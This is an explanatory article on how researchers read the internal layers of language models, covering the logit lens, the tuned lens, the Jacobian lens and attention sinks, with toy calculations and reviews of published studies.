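# What the layers of a language model represent for a single word: the logit lens and other layer-by-layer readings

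## What a model holds at each layer when it reads a word

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Nearly all current ones are decoder-only transformers, which process text from left to right. The model turns each word into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which a stack of layers updates in turn. The model uses the final version to make its prediction. Researchers can examine the vector at any layer. One common technique, the logit lens, applies the model's output step to a vector from before the final layer and lists the words that score highest.

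Results like these have encouraged the simple view that early layers mostly represent the word itself and its familiar categories (money, for "dollar"), while middle layers represent something less tied to wording. Judging this view requires knowing what the vector at a word's position could contain, and most of that follows from how transformers work and how developers train them.

### From a word to a prediction

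The example here is the word "pound" in "She paid a pound for the apples". Before the text reaches the network, a fixed piece of software called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, each a whole word or a piece of one. The list of permitted tokens is the vocabulary. It has 50,257 entries in GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research began, 32,000 in Meta's Llama 2 7B and 128,256 in Llama 3 8B. Common words usually have their own entry. Rarer words are split into pieces, which makes them harder to study. This example treats "pound" as one token.

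Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out the remaining steps for the Llama family, whose design has shaped other open models such as Qwen and Mistral. The model looks up each token in an embedding table and takes out that token's vector. At this stage the vector for "pound" is the same in every sentence that contains the word. (GPT-2 also adds a vector for the position in the text; Llama brings position in later, inside the attention step.) Then come the layers, 32 of them in Llama 2 7B. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its output to the vector:

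h_(l+1) = h_l + attention + feed-forward

Here h_l is the vector at one position after l layers, and h_0 is the embedding. The attention block runs several heads in parallel. Each head compares the vector at "pound" with the vectors at the positions available to it, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions. This can carry information about "paid" to "pound". The feed-forward block uses only the vector at its own position, which it expands into a space typically three or four times larger. It then applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back. Both blocks use a normalised copy of the vector, scaled to a fixed length, while the unscaled original stays in the running sum.

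*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus everything the blocks so far have added, and it does no processing of its own. Information stays in the stream unless a later block cancels it, as some neurons and heads seem to do, so something visible in the vector after layer 20 may date from layer 2. Halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred times as many feed-forward neurons have had the chance to write to the stream as it has dimensions. Different contents therefore have to share space, and any method of reading the stream must pick out some directions and ignore the others.

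After the last layer L the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each vocabulary token:

p(next token) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_L))

Each row of the unembedding matrix W_U produces one score, called a logit, and the softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Elhage and colleagues warn against treating W_U as the inverse of the embedding, because it serves to predict the next token rather than name the current one. They consider a model with no layers, which sends an embedding straight into W_U. The best it can do is predict the tokens that tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Some models, including GPT-2, use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, but *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is uncommon above about 70 billion parameters.

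People who work on language models usually call roughly the first third of the layers "early," the last few "late," and the rest "middle."

### Three contents in one vector

The vector at "pound" may encode which word the model read, what the word means in this sentence (here, a unit of money) and which token is likely to come next ("for", or perhaps "coin"). The training objective leads the model to encode all three in the same few thousand numbers.

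In training, the model receives real text, and its penalty at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. The vector at "pound" therefore starts as the embedding of "pound" and has to end as a good prediction of the next token, "for". Lys and colleagues see a structural tension in this, because the additive stream keeps carrying the old token forward while the penalty depends only on the prediction of the new one.

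The training penalty measures only prediction error, so a model learns to represent a word's meaning because doing so helps with prediction, at this position and at later ones. When the model reaches "apples", its attention heads can use information stored at "pound", so the error at "apples" also shapes what the model learns to store at "pound". *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) tests how much this influence from later errors matters by comparing ordinary models with models trained without it. On an artificial task where advance preparation helped, ordinary models reached losses below 0.1, while the altered models stayed between 0.97 and 1.26, where 1.26 is the loss from always answering zero. On natural language, the gap was small for models of GPT-2's size and became noticeable for Pythia 2.8B, a larger open model. In small models, most of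 the information a word's vector provides to later positions seems to be a by-product of predicting the next token, while larger models store somewhat more information that is useful only later.

There is direct evidence that a layer holds these contents at the same time. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) split the residual stream after a model's fifth layer into groups of directions. One group held almost only the exact current token, a group of 64 dimensions held the previous token and almost nothing about the current one, and a group of 32 held position. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) makes the same point with the word "boat", which is a vehicle that floats and also a lower-case English noun that rhymes with "coat". A model has to represent both kinds of fact, and a researcher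 studying one kind has to separate it from the other.

In published results, the depth at which the input token gives way to the next one differs by model. Lys and colleagues decoded the vectors of Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer Google model, on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and counted how often the five best-matching tokens included the input token or the next one. The next token began to appear more often than the input token around layer 17, but the depth varied by word. In one passage, "chord" had stopped decoding as itself by layer 11, while "musical" still did so at layer 20. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, measured how far each layer's vectors would have to rotate to match the input embeddings or the final vectors. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, they found a sharp turn towards the next token in the first layer.

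The two results don't necessarily conflict, since they come from different models and different measures. A representation can also move away from the input word without losing information about it. *interpreting GPT*, the 2020 blog post in which the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, reports the same abrupt jump after GPT-2's first layer. It also reports that the rare word "plasma" remained strikingly well preserved at its own position in later layers.

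The layers between the first and last may hold another kind of content. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes words found in intermediate layers as "neither pure echoes of the input nor predictions of the next token". The question "what does layer 12 represent for 'pound'?" therefore has several correct answers. A method tuned to next-token prediction will return one and a method tuned to spelling will return another, so the two methods may give different results without contradicting each other.

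### A word cannot see what follows it

In a decoder-only model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Before the softmax, a causal mask adds minus infinity to the score of every later position, which makes its attention weight exactly zero. The mask is needed for training because the model makes predictions at all positions in parallel, and without it the model could copy the answer from the next position.

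"She handed him a pound of butter" and "She handed him a pound coin" are identical up to and including "pound", so the model has the same vector at "pound" in both sentences, at every layer. A human reader who misjudged the word can go back and correct the impression, but the model can only register the right sense at a later position, where attention combines "butter" or "coin" with "pound".

If an experiment on ambiguous words puts the clue after the word, the vector at the word will contain no trace of the clue, so reading that vector can't show whether the model understood the sentence. The experiment has to put the clue before the word or read the vector at a later position.

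### Setting up a reading of one word

The simplest set-up gives the model the word alone, without context that might distract from its meaning or clarify it. Feucht and colleagues tested whether differences between word vectors in Llama 2 7B line up across pairs such as country and currency. Accuracy on currencies was much lower with bare words than with words that followed the phrase "You will have to pay in". They suggest that a currency such as the Brazilian "real" may be unrecognisable on its own. But accuracy on common capital cities and nationality adjectives was slightly higher without added context.

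A carrier sentence such as "You will have to pay in real" fixes the sense of "real" as a currency, but if a layer then shows "money", that may come from either the word or the carrier. Putting "giraffe" in place of "real" would help to tell which. Another option is to average a word's vectors over many natural sentences. This removes most of what individual contexts contribute, but it also blends the word's senses in proportion to their frequency in the corpus. The average for "pound" may then be a mixture of money, weight and hitting that no actual sentence produces.

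Whichever set-up a study uses, it should not put the word in the first position, because that position is unusual in most transformers. It attracts a large share of attention whatever word is there, an effect called an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that the first token frequently receives the largest weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. The vector at the first position also has massive activations, a handful of coordinates that grow several orders of magnitude larger than normal.

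Sun and colleagues put every vocabulary item of seven models in first position, and in each model over 98% of the items developed massive activations (31,887 of 32,000 in Llama 2 7B). This happens partly because the causal mask lets a first token attend only to itself, so its attention block reduces to a linear map that is the same for every prompt. That map moves the vector towards a direction that an early feed-forward block amplifies enormously. In Llama 2 7B, the amplification happens in layer 2, and the massive activations stay in the residual stream until layer 31 cancels them.

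Normalisation then makes the vectors for different words almost the same. The few huge coordinates account for most of a vector's length, so scaling it down shrinks the other coordinates to almost nothing, and the huge ones keep nearly fixed proportions from word to word. A readout that normalises first, as the logit lens does, would tend to give "pound" and "giraffe" much the same list at most layers, which a careless reader could mistake for evidence of an abstract representation.

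The first word's identity has little to do with how much attention it receives. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) reports that in layers 4 to 11 of the smallest GPT-2, tokens in the later half of each 40-token passage directed 56% of their attention to the first position. Erasing the first token's embedding left that figure unchanged, but replacing the first position's position vector with the second's cut it to under 2%. Other architectures produce sinks in other ways, and Sun and colleagues trained a model with far smaller spikes by adding an extra normalisation step after each block, so the size of the problem varies. In any case, putting a start-of-text marker or a few words in front is an easy remedy. Full stops and line breaks can develop the same spikes, so they are also poor places to read from.

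### Lexical and abstract information

Testing whether a vector is "close to the word" or "more like an idea" requires more precise terms. Lexical information is tied to a particular word and includes its form, its part of speech, its dictionary senses and the words usually associated with it. Abstract information stays the same when the wording or the language changes. A study can separate the two by changing one thing, such as the language, and checking what changes in the vector.

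| Change | Example | Lexical information | Abstract information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | "pound" to "POUND" | form changes, senses may not | stays |
| Synonym | "pound" to "quid" | changes | stays |
| Language | "money" to German "Geld" | changes | stays |
| Context | "pound" as money to "pound" as weight | stays | changes |

The last row matters most for currency words. The link between "pound" and money is a fact about the word as well as its meaning, so a model could attach it to the token by simple lookup before using any context. Finding "money" in an early layer could therefore reflect only lexical information. The finding is more interesting if "money" fades when "pound" is a weight, and more interesting still if the same direction is active for the German word "Geld".

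All of these tests have confounds. "Quid" is slangier than "pound", and a translation has its own associations. Context can also mislead, because an attention head may copy "paid" into the vector at "pound" without the model having resolved which sense is meant. "The butcher charged six dollars a pound" is a useful check because the context is about money but "pound" is a unit of weight.

Still, the distinction between a word's meaning and its tokens is measurable. Feucht and colleagues took two sets of attention heads in Llama 2 7B, those that copy a word's meaning from earlier text and those that copy its literal tokens, and used each set's weights as a filter on the residual stream. With the meaning filter, Athens minus Greece plus China landed nearest to Beijing, and accuracy on this sort of arithmetic reached 80%, against 47% for the raw vectors. The token filter did better on changes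 of written form, such as coding minus code plus dance giving "dancing". The two filters overlap, though. Noun plurals worked with either one, as one might expect since "cows" differs from "cow" in both spelling and what it refers to, but the -s on a verb worked only with the token filter.

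## Decoding each layer with the output matrix: the logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens treats a vector from the middle of a model as if it were the last one, which is possible because the vectors at all layers have the same length:

readout at layer l = softmax(W_U · norm(h_l))

This is the model's output formula with h_l in place of h_L. The lens needs no training or labelled examples, and it gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Most published readouts show only the top token or top few.

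The logit lens relies on the assumption that a direction means the same thing at layer l as at the end of the model. A small calculation shows what happens when this assumption holds and when it fails.

### A toy case with three words

A toy model has vectors of two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens. The rows of its unembedding matrix are (1, 0) for "money", (0, 1) for "weight" and (0.6, 0.6) for "the". If we ignore normalisation, a token's logit is the product of the first numbers in the vector and the token's row, plus the product of the second numbers.

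Suppose the vector at "pound" is (0.5, 0.6) after an early layer. The logits are 0.5 for "money", 0.6 for "weight" and 0.66 for "the", so "the" comes first. By a later layer the context has moved the vector to (3, 0.5). The logits are now 3, 0.5 and 2.1, and "money" comes first.

| Vector | "money" | "weight" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early: (0.5, 0.6) | 30.5% | 33.7% | 35.8% |
| Later: (3, 0.5) | 67.2% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
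| Later, rotated by 90 degrees: (−0.5, 3) | 2.4% | 79.8% | 17.8% |
| Rotated vector turned back: (3, 0.5) | 67.2% | 5.5% | 27.3% |

The early vector's two numbers measure "money" and "weight", and neither is reserved for "the". "The" ranks first because its row lies between the other two, which favours any vector that leans weakly towards both. Its lead is only two percentage points, which a list of top tokens would not show. Normalisation can exaggerate this lead. Stretching the early vector to the length of the later one keeps the three tokens in the same order but raises the probability of "the" to 43%.

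The third row shows what happens if the layer stores the same content in rotated coordinates and all later layers have adapted to the rotation. The model's output is unchanged, but the logit lens now returns "weight" at 80%, a wrong answer with a higher probability than the right one had before. Rotating the vector back by 90 degrees recovers "money". A high probability in a readout therefore doesn't rule out this kind of error.

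### What the logit lens found in GPT-2

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist applied the lens to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers. The main test passage was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. At the earliest layers, the top token was often nonsense. Later layers produced words of the right part of speech or register, then better candidates, though some passages skipped a phase. By the middle layers, the token that the last layer would rank first was usually already near the top.

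The wrong readings at intermediate layers were often sensible. After "GPT-3, an", they included "enormous" and "massive". After "aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" before "oregressive". After "model with 175", it showed "million" before the model's final prediction, which was a comma. The text actually continued with "billion".

All of these are candidates for the next token. The word that the model had just read seemed to disappear. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so decoding the raw embedding of "pound" returns something very close to "pound". But after one layer, the readout looked much more like the final output than like the input. nostalgebraist first concluded that GPT-2 immediately converts each token into a prediction and spends the remaining layers refining it.

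An addendum to *interpreting GPT* qualifies this. nostalgebraist had inferred the sudden jump from each layer's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the final output. KL divergence measures how many extra bits it takes to encode one distribution with a code built for another. Two commenters objected that it isn't a distance, because it gives different values in the two directions and steps along a path don't add up, so a large move towards the output need not be an equally large move away from the input. Measured against the input, the change after the first layer was still fast but far smaller. The input token's rank often fell only into the hundreds or thousands, in a vocabulary of about 50,000. How far it fell depended on context, since three commas in one passage followed clearly different paths.

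The "plasma" example shows what the lens can miss. The text was a sentence about people who say "plasma" and mean a state of matter, followed by the opening of a parallel sentence that broke off after the same word. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but at the position where it did so, "plasma" became the top-ranked word in the readout only in the very last layers, even though the repeated phrase "when people say" was a clue available from the start.

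The first "plasma" stayed so well preserved at its own position, nostalgebraist guessed, because early layers keep rare or surprising tokens so that later positions can copy them. The same post includes a counterexample, since "G" and "PT" were not well preserved at their first appearance in the passage. Whatever the mechanism, GPT-2 must have kept enough information about "plasma" to reproduce it, yet the readout at the predicting position showed no sign of this in most layers, so a word can be missing from a logit-lens list even though the model has not lost it.

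### Why intermediate vectors decode at all

It is a little surprising that the lens works on any model, since a rotation defeats it so easily. *interpreting GPT* raises this point with the same thought experiment, in which a model rotates its vectors arbitrarily at every layer and still computes exactly what GPT-2 computes, but the lens produces meaningless readouts.

nostalgebraist's explanation has two parts. The first is that each block adds its output to the vector it receives. Leaving the coordinates alone takes no effort, whereas rotating them would require a block to cancel the old content and write it again elsewhere. The second is weight decay, a common training penalty on the squares of the model's weights. One change of size 1 costs 1 under this penalty, while ten changes of size 0.1 cost 0.01 each, or 0.1 altogether. Training therefore favours spreading a computation over many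 layers in small steps, and small steps in shared coordinates are what the lens needs.

But this argument predicts a gradual change, with early layers resembling the input, late layers resembling the output, and a crossover somewhere in the middle. GPT-2's readouts instead changed abruptly at the first layer. nostalgebraist considered whether the layers might still encode the input indirectly, storing "plasma" as a prediction of whatever usually follows "plasma", and found two problems with this idea. Layers don't share weights, so each would have to learn the encoding separately. Early readouts should also look like plausible guesses made without context, but oddities such as "Garland" were just as common as plausible guesses.

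The addendum narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because the input token turned out to be only better preserved than it first appeared. Chang and Bergen found a sharp turn towards the next token in the first layer of GPT-2 and Pythia, which suggests that the fast first step is real, and neither residual connections nor weight decay accounts for it.

### Failures on other models

How well the logit lens works depends heavily on the model. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracted little from GPT-Neo, a family of open models built to resemble GPT-3, and tried a variant that passes the intermediate vector through the model's last layer before decoding it. *interpreting GPT* links to a notebook with a modified decoder and says it helps dramatically on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) gives a less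 favorable assessment, reporting no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on GPT-Neo-2.7B.

The logit lens failed in another way on BLOOM, a multilingual open model, and OPT 125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half of their layers, the top token was often the input token itself, whereas in GPT-2 the input seemed to disappear immediately. The logit lens would therefore suggest that early layers are "close to the word" in BLOOM but not in GPT-2, though much of the difference could come from how each model's coordinates happen to line up with its unembedding matrix.

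Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens systematically favours some tokens. They averaged its probabilities over a large sample of text and compared the result with the same average for the model's final output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits on this measure.

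A bias this large undermines the popular interpretation that successive readouts show a model revising its beliefs as evidence comes in. A rational forecaster's estimates shouldn't drift in a predictable direction, because anyone who knew the direction could keep making money by betting against the early estimates. The logit lens's readouts do drift predictably, so they can't be a record of properly updated beliefs.

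There are two likely causes. The first is that the final vector is h_l plus everything that later layers add, and the logit lens replaces that addition with zero. Zero is an arbitrary choice if later layers tend to add the same thing every time. In the toy case, suppose the later layers always add (2, 0). The early vector (0.5, 0.6) then becomes (2.5, 0.6), which decodes as "money", but the logit lens decodes (0.5, 0.6) directly and returns "the".

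The other cause is that the coordinates drift from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues compared layers of Pythia 12B by their covariance, meaning the pattern of which numbers in the vector vary together. The further apart two layers were, the less their patterns matched, and the final layer's pattern often differed sharply from those before it. Two coordinates with very high variance complicate the comparison because they dominate the covariance from layer 4 on, but the gradual drift remains visible after removing them.

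### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected both faults by placing a learned map in front of the logit lens:

tuned readout at layer l = softmax(W_U · norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

Each layer has its own A_l and b_l. The square matrix A_l can rotate, stretch and mix the coordinates to correct for drift. The constant vector b_l approximates what later layers add on average. In the toy case, if A_l sends (x, y) to (y, −x) and b_l is zero, the misleading (−0.5, 3) would turn back into (3, 0.5).

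To train the maps, the researchers freeze the model, run ordinary text through it, and adjust A_l and b_l to reduce the KL divergence between the readout at layer l and the model's final distribution at the same position. Every map begins as the identity, which leaves the vector unchanged, so training starts very close to the logit lens. The standard run takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Training the maps for a whole model takes less than an hour on one eight-GPU machine.

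The map is trained to match the model's own output rather than the actual next word in the text. A map trained on the actual next word could score better by learning facts about English that the model doesn't know. W_U stays fixed during training. Learning a new output matrix for each layer would involve far more parameters, and in practice it needed more training and often gave worse predictions.

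The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every depth in the models tested, with much less bias. It also gave usable readouts for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. A map trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with a modest loss of accuracy, and the loss grew as the two layers' covariance patterns became less alike (a rank correlation of −0.78). This is consistent with coordinates that shift gradually from layer to layer. Maps trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it, adding at most 0.3 bits per byte of divergence.

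The choice of lens can reverse a finding about depth. Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer after which Pythia 12B's top answer stopped changing, and tested whether the examples that settled later were also the ones the model had learned later in training. On a data set of paired Quora questions, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on 8 of 11 tasks. Anyone who reports that one kind of input settles deeper than another needs to say which lens they used.

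The researchers also tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same content as the model. They searched for directions whose removal changed the lens's output most, then removed those directions from the model's own vectors. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a 24-layer model, the sizes of the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. They found no direction that had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model. But directions that hardly affected the lens still affected the model slightly, so the model may use content that the lens doesn't show.

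*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how much of the unreadable middle is due to rotated coordinates. It uses a 12-layer model built so that its internal units switch clearly on or off. Oskin decoded what each feed-forward unit writes into the residual stream, rather than the whole stream. With the plain logit lens, 38.7% of the units decoded to a recognisable category of words. Counting units that decoded under either the plain or the tuned lens raised the figure to 65.3%, and in one middle layer it rose from 15% to 73%. About 35% of the units did not decode under either lens.

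Oskin's example is the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", which should continue with "worst". The logit lens showed words like "best" and "worst" only from layer 9. The tuned lens found "worst" among the top five words written at layer 3, and "opposite" at layer 5. The comparison somewhat favors the tuned lens, because Oskin decoded the tuned-lens column at whichever position looked most relevant but the logit-lens column always at the last position. The model is also unusual. Even so, the 35% suggests that some of what middle layers write has no close match in the vocabulary under any linear change of coordinates that the lens learned.

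### What training on the final output can hide

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, which is an odd goal for a tool meant to show what the model represents along the way. Suppose that in the toy model, vectors pointing towards "money" usually lead to a final prediction of "the". Training then favors a map that sends the later vector (3, 0.5) to something like (3, 3). The readout becomes 48% "the", with "money" and "weight" tied at 26%. This is a good forecast of the output but a worse description of the vector than the plain logit lens gave when it returned "money".

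Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this objection in general terms in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research. They argue that the learned maps may obscure intermediate steps, and that the tuned lens skips such steps more aggressively than the logit lens. As evidence, they cite *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens, a readout based on how a vector influences later outputs. They also note that both older lenses show at most what a reader can recover from a vector, which may differ from what the model uses.

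The tuned lens sometimes disagrees with the final answer in an informative way, so it does more than return that answer early. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models a task whose worked examples had wrong labels. The final outputs fell to chance, while tuned readouts from an earlier layer were more accurate. The map for a layer is a single affine function applied to all inputs, so it can learn regular associations but can't reproduce everything that later layers do to a particular sentence. For a common word, those associations may be exactly what the researcher hoped to see. If "pound" as money usually comes before "for" or "of", a tuned lens is likely to turn that sense of the word into a prediction of "for" or "of".

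Any network that builds useful features in stages would give better predictions at deeper layers, so this improvement also doesn't show that the model is revising a running guess. For example, an image classifier might detect edges in its first layers, then shapes, then faces. A lens trained on each layer to predict the final label would improve steadily, even though the early layers contain nothing that could reasonably be called a guess about the label.

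### Common words at the first layer

This matters for the most detailed study of early readouts so far, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* by Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026). They applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B as the models processed Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. They grouped each model's tokens by how often they occur in Wikipedia and recorded the top-ranked token's group at each layer.

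Early readouts consisted largely of the most common English tokens. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most frequent tokens ranked first in more than 75% of cases, though these ten made up only about a third of the model's final predictions and roughly a quarter of the text. By the final layer, the top token had changed in about 80% of those cases, and in close to 100% of the cases where a rarer token had ranked first at layer 1.

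Gupta and colleagues call this "guess-then-refine". They propose that an early layer has little context and no access yet to the facts stored in middle layers, so the model relies on the overall frequency of words. They tested this explanation in several ways, and the tests differ considerably in what they can establish.

One was activation patching, which replaces a vector from one run of the model with a vector from another. While the model answered a multiple-choice question with options A to D, the researchers replaced the vector at the answer position with one from a task whose answers were "positive" and "negative". The model still answered with a letter when they did this in early layers, but past a certain depth it answered "positive" or "negative". For three of the four models, this switch came at about the layer where the tuned lens had first shown all the permitted options at the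 top of its list. In Llama 3 8B the two layers didn't match, partly because words such as "neutral", which wasn't an option, took up places near the top of the list.

This is good evidence that the tuned lens can track something real about a model's progress through a multiple-choice task. But the experiment doesn't test the common words decoded at the first layer. To test those, one would have to take an early vector that decodes as "the", remove whatever makes it decode that way, and see whether the model becomes less likely to output "the".

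The early-exit experiments by Gupta and colleagues address the question more directly. They stopped at an intermediate layer, decoded a token, and checked whether it matched the final prediction. At layer 10, a match was almost twice as likely when the final token was a function word or punctuation mark as when it was a noun, verb or adjective. However, they decoded these tokens with the tuned lens, so the check isn't independent of the method it is meant to support. A match also doesn't by itself show that the model has already determined its prediction, because a lens that returned "the" at every position would match whenever the final prediction was "the".

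The tuned lens itself may be producing the common words. With the plain logit lens, Gupta and colleagues found the reverse pattern, with tokens outside the thousand most frequent dominating the early layers. They attributed this to the logit lens failing at that depth. Their explanation is plausible, because tens of thousands of tokens fall outside the top thousand and a nearly random readout would usually pick one of them. But it means that the central finding depends on the tuned lens, which the logit lens contradicts.

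In one of two further checks on the tuned lens, they compared each vocabulary token's average probability in early tuned readouts with its average in the final output, and the two matched closely. I would expect this from the training alone, however, because the lens is trained to match the final output, and when an early layer provides little information, the lens will match the average output.

 

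In the second, stronger check, the researchers retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B while cutting the weight of "the" in the training loss by a factor of 1,000, which made it count about as much as a much rarer token. In early layers "the" was still the second most common top token. This rules out the simplest artefact, in which "the" comes first only because it was so frequent in the training data. But the lens might still default to common words when an affine map can extract little from a vector, just as the toy vector (0.5, 0.6) decoded as "the" without containing it. Gupta and colleagues argue that an artefact of the loss would appear at every layer, whereas common words dominate only the early ones. However, this default would also be confined to the early layers, because an affine map can extract more from later vectors.

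A model that used the current word perfectly and ignored everything else would also put common tokens first much of the time, since "of" follows "pound" more often than any particular noun does. The top token alone can't distinguish this model from one that has no information about the word. The rest of the list could help. If "sterling" ranked far higher after "pound" than after "giraffe", that would show the model was using the word. The early readouts are therefore good evidence that specific predictions come later, but weak evidence about what the first layers represent for the word itself. They neither support nor count against the idea that early layers mainly hold familiar categories such as money.

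### The depth at which different words settle

The same study recorded the layer at which the model's eventual prediction first reached the top of the tuned readout. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" reached the top at around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives at about layer 20. The gap probably exaggerates how early the model settles on determiners, because they benefit from the stopped-clock effect. However, Gupta and colleagues found a similar order when they recorded the last time a token entered the top ranks instead of the first.

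The layer at which a word becomes the top prediction depends on how predictable the preceding text makes it, as well as on the type of word. The same word can therefore settle early or late. For correct three-token factual answers, such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction at around layer 27 of Pythia-6.9B, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. Once "New York" is in the text, "City" is easy to predict.

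*LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026), a master's project at the University at Buffalo, found a similar ordering with the plain logit lens. It used 2,500 sentences and two small models, GPT-2 and the 28-layer Qwen3-0.6B. Rathi tracked the rank of the correct next token and counted the token as settled once its rank stayed the same for five layers in a row. In Qwen3-0.6B, conjunctions settled at layer 21.9 on average and proper nouns at layer 27.9, with determiners and prepositions in between. The order was similar across news, scientific, creative and social-media text.

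The averages depend heavily on the scoring rules. Rathi assigned the last layer's number to tokens that never settled, so an average of 27.9 out of 28 means that almost no proper noun settled before the end. Rathi also left out tokens that settled before layer 10, where the logit lens is unreliable, which raises every average. A token can hold an exact rank much more easily at first place than at three-thousandth, where small changes in other tokens' scores will move it, so words that the model predicts badly are likely to appear to settle late. The top token did not match the actual next word at any layer for 81.4% of verbs, compared with 32.6% of determiners.

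These choices help explain why determiners settle at around layer 25 of 28 in one study and first become the top prediction at around layer 5 of 32 in the other. The studies agree on the ordering, but their layer numbers aren't comparable. Rathi concludes that the pattern is a general property of transformers, but two small models are weak evidence for such a broad claim. A safer conclusion is that predictable words tend to reach a stable readout at earlier layers than unpredictable ones.

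In both studies, the part of speech is that of the next word. When the model has read "paid a" and is about to produce "pound", the results show how early "pound" emerges as a prediction. Finding how early the model represents "pound" as a noun after reading it requires a method aimed at the current word, because this happens at a different position.

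## Jacobian and relevance lenses: are early layers readable?

The tuned lens corrects for drifting coordinates by learning to predict the model's output, which can obscure the intermediate content researchers want to see. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead derives its correction by measuring how the model's later layers respond to small changes in a vector. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

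### From a small change to a list of words

Take the vector at "pound" after layer l and add a tiny amount to one of its numbers. The change passes through every later layer at that position. Attention also carries it to the positions that follow, so the final vectors at "for", "the" and "apples" shift slightly too. If the change is small enough, doubling it doubles every shift. A single matrix, the Jacobian, can therefore describe how the vector at position t affects the final vector at position t′:

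∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(l, t)

The entry in row i and column j gives the change in the i-th final number for each unit of change in the j-th number at layer l. Each prompt has one such matrix for every pair of positions in which t′ is the same as t or comes later. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text like that used in pretraining:

J_l = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(l, t)

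This leaves one square matrix per layer. To read a vector, the lens multiplies it by the matrix and applies the model's usual output step:

J-lens readout at layer l = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h_l))

If J_l is the identity matrix, the formula becomes the logit lens. The logit lens therefore amounts to assuming that a small change at layer l reaches the end of the model unaltered. This is nearly true in the last few layers, where the two lenses agree closely.

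In the toy model from the previous section, the logit lens decoded the rotated vector (−0.5, 3) as "weight" when the right answer was "money". The Jacobian corrects this. Suppose the later layers turn any vector (x, y) into (y, −x). Adding 0.01 to the first number then lowers the second number of the final vector by 0.01, and adding 0.01 to the second number raises the first number of the final vector by 0.01. The Jacobian is therefore the same quarter turn, so it sends (−0.5, 3) to (3, 0.5), which decodes as "money".

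A tuned lens could learn this rotation as well, but it would also learn any constant that the later layers add, such as the (2, 0) in the earlier example. Adding a constant doesn't alter the effect of a small change, so the constant doesn't appear in the Jacobian and the J-lens leaves it out. This makes the J-lens poor at predicting the model's next token. In Sonnet 4.5, it matched the model's predictions less well than both the tuned lens and the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues count this as an advantage, because they want to find what the model is using in its computation rather than predict its next token.

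They also found that through about the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens almost entirely because it adds a constant, which is the same whatever word the model has read. The tuned lens's matrix hardly changed the vectors' directions in these layers, and without the constant, its readouts were almost identical to the logit lens's. If this also holds for the four models that Gupta and colleagues studied, the common words they decoded at the first layer came from the lens and not from the vectors.

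### Why the average matters

A Jacobian from one prompt combines a direction's general tendency to make the model output a word with effects specific to that prompt. In the toy model, suppose that in one sentence the later layers also add the original second number to the final second number. The map then sends (−0.5, 3) to (3, 3.5), and "the" ranks first with a logit of 3.9. In another sentence the extra effect has the opposite sign, and the map gives (3, −2.5). The average of the two is (3, 0.5) again, which decodes as "money". Effects in real prompts won't cancel this neatly, but averaging over many prompts shrinks those that depend on one sentence and keeps those that most sentences share.

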